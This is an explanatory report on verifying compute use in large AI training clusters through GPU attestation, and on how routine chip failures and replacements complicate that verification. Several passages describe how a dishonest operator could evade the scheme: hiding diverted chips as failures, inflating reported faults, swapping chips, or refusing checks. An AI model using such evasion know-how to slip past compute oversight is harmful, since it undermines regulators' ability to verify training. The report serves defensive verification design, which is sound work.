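# Attesting large GPU clusters when chips fail and are replaced

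## What attesting a whole GPU cluster means, and why failed chips complicate it

Companies train large AI models on clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many arithmetic operations in parallel. The largest clusters link tens of thousands of GPUs, and some link more than a hundred thousand. Attestation lets a chip prove its identity and what software it runs to someone who cannot inspect it, by producing a signed statement rooted in a key held in its hardware. Collective attestation covers a group of devices as one unit, including which devices belong to the group. The operator, which owns or runs the cluster, supplies the evidence, and an outside party, the verifier, checks it.

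Attestation is commercially available for single GPUs, but no published system yet attests a whole training cluster while handling routine chip failures. In a large cluster some hardware is nearly always broken, and the operator keeps replacing it. A workable scheme has to accept that some chips will be missing, but a dishonest operator could use any accepted absence to hide something.

### Why outsiders might want the proof

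The demand comes mainly from rules that apply once a model's training compute passes a threshold. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications used to make a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its provider must then assess and mitigate systemic risks and report serious incidents, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

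The US federal counterpart, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until a second order revoked it in January 2025. The 10²⁶ figure remains part of the debate over state law. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called it a starting point when it backed California's SB 53. Since June 2026 Anthropic has argued for 10²⁵ instead, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the same report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A lower threshold would cover smaller training runs, and therefore smaller clusters.

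All of these regimes have relied on what developers report about themselves. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means of checking that a reported compute figure is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. A domestic regulator can perhaps accept this because it can impose fines and learn from whistleblowers, but rival states have far fewer alternatives. Proposals for treaties with mutual verification, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, remain conceptual or in early negotiation, and Ansari judges that they depend on mechanisms that do not yet exist at the required grade. Uuk noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) that Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, with 20 other signatories and the backing of the EU, but that Washington opposes international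 regulation.

Companies might also want to reassure one another. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all the GPU-hours they use and let a third-party auditor verify a public summary. Other pacing schemes would not count chips. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text before its later stages of training. Such a limit could be enforced only on training runs that outsiders know about, so they would still need to know which chips are doing what.

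### How one chip attests

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the general terms. An attester produces evidence about itself, and a verifier appraises that evidence against reference values and a policy. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study, traces how this works on NVIDIA's GPUs.

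Each GPU reaches the customer with a unique secret, the device identity key, fused into its hardware. A chain of certificates links that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. When the GPU starts up, code in unchangeable memory loads and authenticates the firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. The GPU then derives a second key, the attestation key, from its fused secret and measurements of that firmware. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a piece of code, and it changes if anyone alters the code. The device identity key signs a certificate that ties the attestation key to the physical chip.

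The verifier now challenges the GPU by sending it a nonce, a random number that the verifier has not used before. For the equivalent command on its network hardware, NVIDIA specifies 32 random bytes, new for each request. The GPU writes the nonce into a report and signs the report with the attestation key, a step that *EnclaveX* (2026) also describes for NVIDIA's Hopper generation. An operator therefore cannot replay a good report from last week, because it lacks the new nonce.

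The report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. On receiving it the verifier does the following:

- It checks the certificate chain up to a root certificate of which it keeps its own copy, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one.
- It asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain has lost its validity.
- It checks the signature on the report, then compares the records with the values that NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.

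If everything matches, the verifier knows that a genuine chip with known firmware signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce. This assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's keys, since anyone with a stolen key can forge evidence. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the attester's state might change immediately after it generates the evidence. They also note that a nonce dates the signature only roughly and does not show when the device collected the values it signed. A verifier who wants assurance throughout a three-month training run therefore has to keep requesting new evidence.

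### From one chip to a cluster

A claim about a cluster might be that a specific set of 10,000 GPUs, and no others, carried out a particular training run between 1 March and 31 May. Valid reports from all 10,000 support the claim that those GPUs are genuine. They don't show that no other GPUs took part, and they provide little evidence for the dates.

The verifier needs a list of the chips that belong to the cluster, because a genuine chip may not be part of it. Birkholz and colleagues give the similar example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A chip on the current list is a member, and a period during which the list does not change is a membership epoch. Without a list, the operator can choose which chips to show the verifier. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying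 Responsible AI Development*, use the term selective reporting for when a developer presents sound measurements from some of its devices and conceals the rest.

No component is an obvious choice for attesting to the list. The attestation architecture models a group as a composite device, and its standard example is a large network router. Each slot in the router produces its own evidence, and a main slot, the lead attester, collects it and adds evidence about the layout of the whole router. But a router is a box with a known number of slots. In a GPU cluster, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, a server's main processor can detect its own connections but may have no information about the wider topology, while switches and network cards receive information only about devices directly attached to them. The management software has information about the whole cluster, but it runs under the control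 of the operator, whose honesty is in question.

Newer hardware helps with part of this. On systems with several of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, traffic between the GPUs is encrypted, and a GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain has been verified, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This shields the data from the host computer, but it does not by itself give an outsider a record of which chips were connected by those links over three months.

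Some hardware also never appears on any list. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to verify a cluster by monitoring its connection to the outside world. It treats preventing undeclared compute as a separate goal and leaves it out of scope. This separation is reasonable, because finding a secret data centre requires other tools, such as purchase records and power measurements. But the two problems overlap, because a working chip that is removed from the list as "broken" becomes undeclared compute.

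### Why one failure stops everything

The standard way to train a large model is synchronous. Each replica, a group of GPUs that holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the data and calculates a gradient, a set of small corrections to the model's parameters. The replicas then exchange and average their gradients and apply the same update. No replica can start the next step until every gradient has arrived, so if one GPU fails, the exchange never completes and the job stops. The operator removes or restarts the faulty machine and loads the latest checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state), and all the GPUs repeat the work they had done since that copy.

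In clusters of tens of thousands of GPUs, events like this happen every few hours or more often. Many are interruptions, such as software crashes, which stop the job but remove no hardware. Others end in a removal, when a chip or server leaves for repair or for good and a spare replaces it. The rate at which members leave and join is the cluster's churn.

Replacing failed chips is a problem for any scheme built on a fixed list of chips. O'Gara and colleagues discuss a scheme in which the chips in a set connect at high speed only to one another. They note that failure rates in large clusters are too high to ignore, so a workable mechanism has to let operators swap chips. Their open research questions include whether the list of permitted chips can be updated securely to allow this.

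### Eight silent chips

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 members and the verifier challenges each of them every hour. On Tuesday eight chips return no valid reply, and on Wednesday the verifier again receives 1,000 valid replies. This leaves eight simultaneous one-day attestation gaps, which are periods for which the verifier has no valid evidence about a chip.

The mundane explanation for missing reports is a fault. Servers for AI training commonly hold eight GPUs, so one bad power supply or network card could stop exactly eight from reporting. The chips may even have been working normally. Intel's attestation service passes GPU evidence on to NVIDIA for checking, and Intel warns that it returns no result when NVIDIA's service is down and that the nonce can expire during a long delay. In schemes that date evidence by periodic markers instead of nonces, a verifier that stores too few recent markers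 will also discard a fresh report as stale.

Another explanation is that the operator unplugged the server from the monitored network and ran a different job on it. Alpay and Alpay (2026) acknowledge in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that a host with physical control can cut the power or refuse to run a check, and a refusal looks the same as a breakdown from outside.

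The eight chips that answer on Wednesday may not be the eight that answered on Monday. Hardware keys make a substitution visible if the verifier compares identities instead of just counting replies. For chips with no usable attestation key, Alpay and Alpay measure tiny differences in memory timing across the chip and use the pattern as a fingerprint. Their method told two GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but the two were different products. A like-for-like replacement requires telling apart two chips of the same model, and for that they rely on earlier research. An honest repair and a dishonest swap both replace eight old identities with eight new ones, so the verifier learns that the chips changed but not where the old ones went.

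A valid reply is good evidence that a chip was present, but a missing reply alone does not show which of these cases occurred. A gap in replies can hide a chip that is unaccounted for and working elsewhere, a period of undeclared work, such as a day, by a chip that later returns, or a swap in which another chip takes the first one's place and the first is no longer tracked. A count of valid replies shows only that something is missing. Frequent challenges shorten the time that an operator can hide, and a list of chip identities reveals a swap.

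Whether 0.8% of a cluster's chips matters depends on the size of the cluster. Assume that each chip delivers 4×10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak of an NVIDIA H100. In a cluster of 1,000 chips, 0.8% is eight chips, which perform about 2.8×10²⁰ FLOP in a day. That is roughly one part in 36,000 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and should not concern a regulator. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, 0.8% is 800 chips, which would perform enough FLOP to reach the threshold in about a year.

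Ordinary idle capacity can easily be larger than that. Dean and Larsen's example disclosure lists 7% of a company's compute as idle, made up of spare machines kept ready, downtime and new racks not yet in use. The figure is illustrative, not measured, but it is nearly nine times the share that stopped responding here.

A rule for handling absences can raise a false alarm by treating an honest failure as a violation, or miss a violation by treating a hidden chip as a failure. (The internet architecture document calls the discarding of good evidence a "false negative"; in the terms used here, it leads to a false alarm.) If the rule requires an inquiry after any silence longer than an hour, it will catch the diverted server, but inspectors will also have to visit for every dead power supply. Eventually the operator will resent the visits and the verifier will stop taking the alarms seriously.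 The rule could instead have an absence allowance, a number of missing members that it accepts without further inquiry. If the allowance is 1%, Tuesday's eight missing chips will pass unexamined, whatever they were doing, and so would ten chips that the operator had diverted for good.

If the verifier knows only how many chips are silent, relaxing the rule to avoid one error makes the other more likely. A repair log that the verifier can check, or the identities of the silent chips, can help reduce both. For example, a count of ten silent chips every day for a month could mean a different ten each day, which is roughly what random faults with quick repairs would produce, or the same ten throughout. The second pattern deserves a closer look, though slow repairs would also produce it.

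## What operators' failure records show

Several companies that train large models have published counts of failures in their clusters, usually in papers about software that recovers from them. These operators weren't trying to satisfy a verifier, so their counts indicate how often chips stop responding or are removed when nobody is cheating.

### How often training stops

The best-known record comes from Meta's 2024 training of Llama 3 405B on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days. It had planned 47 of them, for firmware updates or changes to the training, and the other 419 were unexpected. The run took about 21.2 million GPU-hours (16,384 GPUs for 1,296 hours), so there was about one unexpected interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, a rate that can be compared across clusters of different sizes.

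*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) analyses 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters built from A100s, the generation before the H100. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. Two more records cover newer chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rack-scale system, in which the 72 GPUs of one rack share a fast internal network.

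| Cluster | What the operator counted | Count | GPU-hours per event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3: 16,384 H100s, 54 days | Unexpected interruptions | 419 | 50,700 | Meta |
| Research cluster RSC-1: 16,000 A100s, 11 months | Failures of jobs on more than 128 GPUs | 6.50 per 1,000 server-days | 29,500 | Kokolis and colleagues |
| Research cluster RSC-2: 8,000 A100s, 11 months | The same | 2.34 per 1,000 server-days | 82,100 | Kokolis and colleagues |
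| Later Meta job: about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions | 2.3 per 1,000 server-days | 83,500 | Salpekar and colleagues |
| 504 B200s, 55 days | Failure events | 17 | 39,100 | Lablup |
| 6,144 GB300s, 20.2 days | Recoveries | 103 | 28,900 | Reflection AI |

The conversions from server-days assume eight GPUs per server. On that basis, the highest rate is about three times the lowest, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an event every 17 to 50 minutes. The events are not all of the same kind, because Lablup's 17 include cases of poor performance as well as outright failures. With so few events, sampling error alone means Lablup's true figure could be anywhere between about 24,000 and 67,000 GPU-hours per event. Reflection AI's run lasted 21.9 days, but the company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of them.

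Early large runs were interrupted more often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta's OPT-175B training run needed more than 105 restarts on 992 A100s, or one every 14 hours and one per 14,000 GPU-hours. Newer chips have not brought steady improvement since then, and the newest hardware in the table has the highest rate. Reflection AI found that the frequency of interruptions depended more on the cluster than on the company's training software.

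Even a single cluster's failure rate varies widely. On RSC-1, the monthly average ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, or from one per 77,000 GPU-hours to one per 11,000. A faulty driver caused many of the failures in late 2023, and bad network links on a handful of servers caused a spike in the summer of 2024. If a verifier had set an allowance from the yearly average, an honest operator would have had nearly three times the expected number of failures in the worst month.

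New health checks also raised the RSC-1 rate by exposing failures that had probably been there all along. All the figures above are operators' own counts, and none of these operators had a reason to feign a failure, since every interruption wasted expensive computing time. Under a verification regime, however, a failure would also excuse a missing chip, so an operator that wanted more excuses could install more sensitive checks and report the results truthfully. The published rates are therefore a reasonable baseline for honest clusters, but they cannot be used to estimate how far a dishonest operator could inflate its count before anyone noticed.

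### Figures that do not add up

Meta's often-quoted table of the 419 unexpected interruptions during Llama 3 training lists 148 GPU faults as 30.1% of the total, but the correct share is 35.3%. The counts in the table sum to 419, so the error is in the percentage.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the same run as having a hardware failure every 2.78 hours. That interval is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones and software bugs. Unexpected interruptions of every kind came about 3.1 hours apart. The paper's own failure totals are also slightly off. The text reports 38,236 explicit failures (those with a clear error message) and 5,948 implicit ones over three months, but the table's rows add up to 39,687 and 6,096.

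A larger discrepancy affects planning for the biggest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues write that Meta's production data show a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, and they use this figure to motivate their recovery experiment on 98,000 GPUs. Scaling up the rate from their own 32,000-GPU job gives one about every 50 minutes, a difference they do not explain. The 18-minute figure may come from the older RSC-1 rate, which gives almost exactly that result when scaled to 100,000 GPUs. Failures may also grow faster than the number of chips, since a cluster of that size spans several buildings and needs more network equipment per GPU. Lablup quotes an estimate from other researchers of one failure every 30 minutes, which agrees with the Llama 3 rate. Until someone publishes a count from a long run at this scale, designers should plan for a failure every 18 to 50 minutes.

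### What breaks

Meta's two large training jobs show how the causes can shift.

| Cause | Llama 3 | 32,000-GPU job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU processor | 148 (35.3%) | 50 (7.4%) |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory | 72 (17.2%) | 155 (22.9%) |
| Devices on the server's internal PCIe links | not listed | 122 (18.0%) |
| Communication timeouts | 7 (1.7%) | 61 (9.0%) |
| Software bugs | 54 (12.9%) | 48 (7.1%) |
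| Operating-system faults and reboots | not listed | 77 (11.4%) |
| Host maintenance | 32 (7.6%) | 42 (6.2%) |
| Network switches and cables | 35 (8.4%) | 36 (5.3%) |
| Silent data corruption and other numerical faults | 6 (1.4%) | 37 (5.5%) |
| Solid-state drives | 3 (0.7%) | 30 (4.4%) |
| Everything else | 62 (14.8%) | 20 (2.9%) |

Salpekar and colleagues attribute the fall in GPU processor faults to earlier fixes for specific failure modes and to aggressive isolation of malfunctioning GPUs. Memory is now the leading cause of interruptions, mostly because other causes became less frequent. The 678 interruptions in the second column imply a job of roughly 57 million GPU-hours, so memory faults fell from 3.4 to 2.7 per million GPU-hours while processor faults fell from 7.0 to 0.9. Numerical faults more than doubled, from 0.3 to 0.65.

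The same paper puts the share of hardware-related interruptions at 78%. The rows that name a piece of hardware, plus the numerical faults, add up to only 65%, so the higher figure must include some ambiguous rows, such as timeouts or reboots. A timeout means only that some GPU failed to finish a joint operation within several minutes. Kokolis and colleagues warn that the GPU that reports the timeout is often healthy and waiting for another one.

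Other clusters have different weak points. Lablup reproduces a ByteDance record covering more than 10,000 GPUs, in which memory errors made up 38.9% of failures. On Lablup's own B200s, the largest identified group was errors on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, with five of the 17 events. Part of this difference comes from what each operator could detect, because Lablup relied mainly on error codes from the GPU driver, which do not cover faults in network cards or optical cables.

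Network faults can prevent a working chip from reaching the verifier. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites Alibaba figures showing that each month 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switch fail, and 0.051% of those switches suffer a critical error or crash. With one link per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose about 57 links a month. If attestation traffic used the same links, each loss would cause an attestation gap even though the GPU still worked.

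### Most interruptions remove nothing

For a membership list, the important number is how many chips leave, which is much smaller than the number of interruptions. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) separates failures by what recovery requires. In a hardware-operable failure, training processes crash or hang, but the job can resume on the same GPUs without a reset, repair or replacement. For example, a contained memory error can kill a process and disable a few regions of memory while the rest of the GPU remains usable. In a fatal failure, the hardware needs a reset, repair or replacement before the job can resume on it.

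The published shares of failures resolved by each remedy vary widely. Wan and colleagues examined 19 ByteDance jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs. Removing machines flagged by real-time checks resolved 32.52% of failures, retrying resolved 22.70%, and returning to an earlier version of the code resolved 9.20%. These percentages are given to two decimals but are consistent with a total of only 163 failures. Kim and colleagues cite a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the processes resolved 73% of failures.

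The widest gap between restarts and GPU faults comes from a cluster that runs finished models for users. *Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,762 restarts in 18 weeks on 918 NVIDIA GPUs, one per 480 GPU-hours. It classifies a restart as leaving the GPU intact only if the service came back on the same GPUs, the server lost no usable GPU in the meantime, and the machine reported no serious hardware error that week. Of the restarts, 4,443 met all three conditions, and the other 1,319 were ambiguous. Only three recorded faults required a GPU reset, one per 925,000 GPU-hours. The ratio of restarts to resets would not carry over to a training cluster, because serving software crashes for many reasons that do not arise in training. It does show that a count of restarts can greatly overstate how many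 chips broke.

Whether a fault leads to a removal also depends on the operator's policy. When NVIDIA's driver reports a contained memory error (code 94), Lablup restarts the affected job and leaves the server in service, whereas the cluster that Saereesitthipitak and colleagues describe resets the GPU. Restarting the job should not affect the chip's attestation, except possibly to delay it. After a reset, the chip boots again and has to produce fresh evidence, but its identity stays the same. The list of members changes only when a chip is physically removed.

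Operators also remove hardware that works. When a job hangs without an error message, ByteDance's software compares what the processes on each machine were doing at that moment, finds the outliers, and removes the whole group of machines they belong to. Wan and colleagues describe one case in which it removed six machines at once. Several days of testing then found defective GPUs in two of them, so the other four had been removed unnecessarily. Removing the whole group is sensible because thousands of GPUs would otherwise stand idle while engineers looked for the fault, but it means that an honest operator will regularly declare healthy chips suspect.

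Removing a server also often takes out working GPUs because the fault is in another part. Kokolis and colleagues identified 40 servers that repeatedly caused failures and classified their faults. About 39% were outside the GPUs, in memory modules, network cards, power supplies, processors or optical parts. Such a fault makes all eight of the server's GPUs unavailable, though an operator could in principle move them to another machine.

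The records give only a rough figure for the share of hardware that fails in a month. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) quotes an IBM figure of 2–5% of servers. This is compatible with the record of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, interruptions would affect at most 6.9% of servers in 30 days, or about 4.5% if only those with a named hardware cause counted. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, a monthly rate of 2–5% would mean hardware failures in 250 to 625 servers, which hold 2,000 to 5,000 GPUs.

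A job can also lose chips that have not failed. On Meta's research clusters, large jobs have priority and displace smaller ones. Kokolis and colleagues saw one 1,024-GPU job fail and restart 35 times, which displaced other jobs 548 times and affected more than 7,000 GPUs. The list of chips in each job would have changed constantly, even though the list for the whole cluster would have stayed almost the same.

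### Repair times are mostly missing

Published recovery times usually measure how long a job takes to resume on other hardware, not how long the broken server takes to return to service. After a failure, for example, Reflection AI's run took a median of 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step and about another half-hour to regain 90% of its normal speed.

Operators have published only partial information on repairs. Reflection AI, ByteDance and Meta report some durations, but none has published a distribution of repair times or the share of servers that never returned. Reflection AI first tries a software reboot, then cuts and restores power, and refers faults that remain to the vendor. Every repaired server must then pass a 2 to 2.5 hour stress test of its GPUs, processor and connections, so even the quickest repair keeps a server out of service for at least two hours. ByteDance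 needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find machines with one silent fault. At Meta, investigations of numerical faults took from several hours to several days.

The lack of a published norm for repair times is the most serious gap in the data. At the same failure rate, three-week repairs leave about a hundred times as many chips absent as five-hour repairs, and an absence allowance has to reflect that difference (a later section calculates the expected number of absent chips). An operator could also extend an ordinary repair by a week, and a verifier would have no norm to compare it with.

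Spare chips complicate the count further. Reflection AI assigns only 16 of the 18 servers in each rack to the main job. For a main job on 6,144 GPUs, this implies 96 racks with 768 spare GPUs, one ninth of those installed. The spares run lower-priority work until the main job needs them, so a replacement chip may have been computing something else minutes before it joined.

### The same few machines

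Failures concentrate on a small number of servers. Kokolis and colleagues found 40 bad servers, which made up 1.2% of one cluster and 1.7% of the other. Ordinary health checks had missed them, so the researchers looked at each server's 28-day history, including repair tickets, distinct error codes and the number of times it had left service. After Meta dealt with these servers, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14% to 4%. In Meta's later job, all 37 interruptions from numerical faults came from seven servers.

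In Lablup's cluster, three of 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions over 73 days. An exclusion means that the operator kept a server out of a job spanning several machines. Lablup cautions that an exclusion does not prove a defect. Some excluded servers had confirmed faults, some had only been slow, and engineers excluded others as a precaution.

In these records, honest clusters regularly have the same chips missing day after day, because a few bad machines fail, return and fail again. As the previous section noted, this pattern deserves a closer look than a different set of chips missing each day. It is a reason to ask for the repair history, but on its own it is weak evidence of diversion.

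### Many chips at once

Wan and colleagues treat failures as independent events on single machines and call simultaneous failures of several machines extremely rare. ByteDance relies on that assumption to decide how many spare machines to keep. At Reflection AI, however, several power events made the entire fleet unusable, and in a separate training run of about 10,500 GPUs, one large fault took down several 72-GPU racks together. The company also saw individual servers crash and become unreachable without warning, mostly because of power faults. A remote verifier could not distinguish such a crash from someone unplugging the server.

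Shared software can have a similar effect over a longer period. Salpekar and colleagues trace an increasing number of failures to a firmware bug that forced drives into a read-only state. Every server with the same drive and firmware is exposed to such a bug. Kokolis and colleagues expect the problem to grow with rack-scale systems, because the unit of repair becomes a rack instead of a server, and one repair would take 72 GPUs out of service instead of eight.

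An absence allowance based on the average failure rate, assuming that chips fail independently, would therefore trigger a false alarm at the first power cut. Large simultaneous losses leave a verifier much more evidence to check elsewhere than a single server that stops responding. A power cut that stops thousands of GPUs should appear in the building's electricity readings. Reflection AI's provider, a separate company, repaired most of the power-related server failures and so could also confirm them.

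### Chips that attest correctly and compute wrongly

In silent data corruption, a chip produces wrong results without raising an error. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists three origins for the lasting faults that cause it: manufacturing defects that testing missed, latent defects that emerge early in a chip's life, and wear. Some of these faults leave a bit stuck at 0 or 1. Others slow a signal slightly, so the chip latches a wrong value only at certain voltages or clock frequencies, and the error comes and goes.

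The researchers simulated such defects in the circuit design of the H100. A stuck bit in the unit that multiplies matrices corrupted small patches of the result, always in the same bit position. A defect in a line of cache memory corrupted an entire row. They then injected such errors into 7,664 training runs. Models tolerated infrequent errors fairly well, but faults in certain circuits, or combined with certain number formats, could ruin a run even at moderate rates.

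Estimates of how often silent corruption occurs vary. Meta blamed it for six interruptions of the Llama 3 run, about one every nine days, and Tyagi and colleagues report Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Numerical faults caused 5.5% of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, yet Kokolis and colleagues say that users of Meta's research clusters rarely had cause to complain about silent corruption. Smaller jobs may suffer less from it, or their users may not notice it, and any count leaves out undetected cases.

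Finding the faulty chip takes effort. In one of Meta's cases, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Engineers worked out which server held that part of the model and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. ByteDance uses a more systematic method when other checks fail. With 24 machines numbered 0 to 23, the software first splits them into six groups of four consecutive machines and reruns a reduced version of the job on each group. It then regroups the machines by the remainder when their number is divided by six and reruns the job. If the error appears first in the group with machines 12 to 15 and then in the group with remainder 1 (machines 1, 7, 13 and 19), the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both groups. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty and that the fault shows up in both rounds.

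Attestation does not detect any of this, because the report that a GPU signs contains hashes of its firmware and configuration, which a worn circuit does not change. A faulty chip can pass every check and stay in the cluster while it damages the model. When the operator does remove it, the verifier sees a chip with valid attestation reports leave because of a fault that may not recur on demand. The best evidence an honest operator could offer for the fault is a repeatable test like the one Meta built, which runs identical training steps on different servers and compares the results. A mismatch would be good evidence of a defect, but a match would not rule one out, because an intermittent fault can stay dormant throughout the test. A verifier who insisted on a mismatch would force the operator to keep some bad chips in service.

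## Experiments with training runs that continue when members drop out

In ordinary synchronous training, one failed chip stops the whole job, so its absence is easy to notice. Elastic training software lets the job continue while members leave and return. This saves a great deal of computing time, but a missing chip no longer stops the run for long. A verifier would therefore need a record of which chips took part at each point, and elastic training software already keeps a similar log.

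### How Meta's system replaces a failed replica

Salpekar and colleagues built their system, Fault Tolerant Hybrid-Shared Data Parallelism (FT-HSDP), because restarts become slower as a cluster grows. Setting up connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding replacement machines took up to five minutes if no spares were ready, and the first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. A full restart of the largest cluster took up to 10 minutes.

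FT-HSDP restarts only the replica that contains the failed GPU. In the main test, 12 replicas of 8,192 H100s each (98,304 GPUs in four buildings) trained a model with several trillion parameters. Each GPU has a numbered position in its replica and exchanges gradients with the GPUs in the same position in the other replicas. A failure and recovery proceed as follows:

1. At the start of each step, every replica reports the number of its next step to a consensus service, a program that gives all replicas the same list of participants. The replicas with the highest number count as healthy and train that step.
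2. If a GPU dies, the GPUs waiting for its gradients give up after 60 seconds.
3. Each surviving replica checks whether all its own GPUs completed the exchange. If they did, they all update the model. If even one did not, the replica discards its gradients and retries the step. Databases use a similar method, two-phase commit, to ensure that either every machine makes a change or none does.
4. The failed replica receives replacement GPUs and restarts while the others continue.
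5. The returning replica reports a step number that is now too low, say 96 when the others are about to train step 100. While they train, it copies the model as it stood after step 99 from a healthy replica. At the end of step 100 it contributes a gradient made up entirely of zeros.

The exchange sums the gradients, so the zeros leave the total unchanged, but the returning replica still receives it. It applies the total to the same weights as the others, so all 12 replicas begin step 101 with identical models. A surviving replica can also fall behind if the failure interrupted its exchange but not its neighbours'. It catches up in the same way.

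One failed GPU takes another 8,191 out of training, nearly all of which still work. If a failure occurs every 18 minutes and each repair takes 10 minutes, the absent replicas account for about 4.6% of the cluster's chip time. A verifier cannot tell from the list of participating replicas what the chips in absent replicas did in the meantime. The list can also overstate participation, because it includes replicas that are catching up and do no training in that step.

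### What Meta measured and what it calculated

Meta ran the full-scale test only once, and briefly. Each GPU performed about 450 trillion FLOP per second with 12 replicas, with 11 after one dropped out, and with 12 again after it returned. This matched the speed without FT-HSDP, so FT-HSDP did not slow training while no chips failed.

When the researchers killed a replica, training stalled for about three minutes. They had expected roughly a minute and a half: 60 seconds for the timeout, a few seconds to rebuild the connections and 20 seconds to repeat the step. A software bug added 45 seconds. Another 45 came from a power smoother, which prevents abrupt changes in the cluster's electricity use and activated because all 98,000 GPUs had paused at once. (Such smoothing may blur short pauses, so a verifier who uses power readings to confirm stoppages should allow for it.) Meta fixed the bug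 and found a way to avoid the power-related delay, but had not repeated the test by publication.

The replica's return caused a second stall of about 100 seconds. Its first step was slow, and the other replicas may also have waited for it to finish loading. The two measured stalls total about 4 minutes 40 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues' headline figure of three minutes, down from 10, is correct only if both fixes work as expected.

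Their figures for effective training time, 44% with full restarts and 80% with FT-HSDP, are calculations based on these stalls and one failure every 18 minutes. A full restart wastes 10 of the 18 minutes and leaves 8/18, or 44%. With FT-HSDP, training stalls for three minutes, continues with 11 of the 12 replicas for seven, and has all 12 for the remaining eight:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The published formula has 11/18 where it should have 11/12. As printed, it would give 68%, so the mistake is in the formula, not in the result. With the stalls Meta measured, the answer is 72%.

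The benefit also depends heavily on the failure rate. If failures came every 50 minutes, the rate implied by Meta's 32,000-GPU job, full restarts would achieve 80% and FT-HSDP 93%. FT-HSDP is better at both failure rates, but the headline near-doubling requires the higher one.

Meta tested some of the software before the GPUs were available by emulating the cluster on ordinary processors. In an early version, the call that decides which replicas are healthy took nine seconds at a scale of 100,000 GPUs, nearly half the length of a 20-second step. The engineers reduced this to 0.7 seconds, and the call took the same time in the later GPU run. An attestation check that had to finish before every step would face the same time constraint, which is a good reason to attest when membership changes instead.

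The researchers used only 256 H100s to test whether missing replicas harm the model. They trained models with three billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens (fragments of text) and repeatedly killed replicas. In the harshest setting, three replicas disappeared at once for 4,000 steps, and this happened twice in every 11,000 steps. Progress fluctuated more during the failures, but the final models were about as good as those from uninterrupted runs. Multiplying the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, by the square root of the share of healthy replicas smoothed the fluctuations. Salpekar and colleagues concede that it is questionable whether small experiments predict behaviour at full scale. If they do, the quality of a finished model will not help a verifier estimate how many chips were missing during training.

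### Google's experience with fewer chips

Google has used elastic training in production on its own AI chips (TPUs). Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a run spread over several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centres. When hardware fails, the system drops the affected slice (a smaller group of chips) and continues with the rest. Training loses tens of seconds per interruption, whereas waiting for healthy replacements would take 10 minutes or more. It then runs at about 97% of normal speed until the slice recovers.

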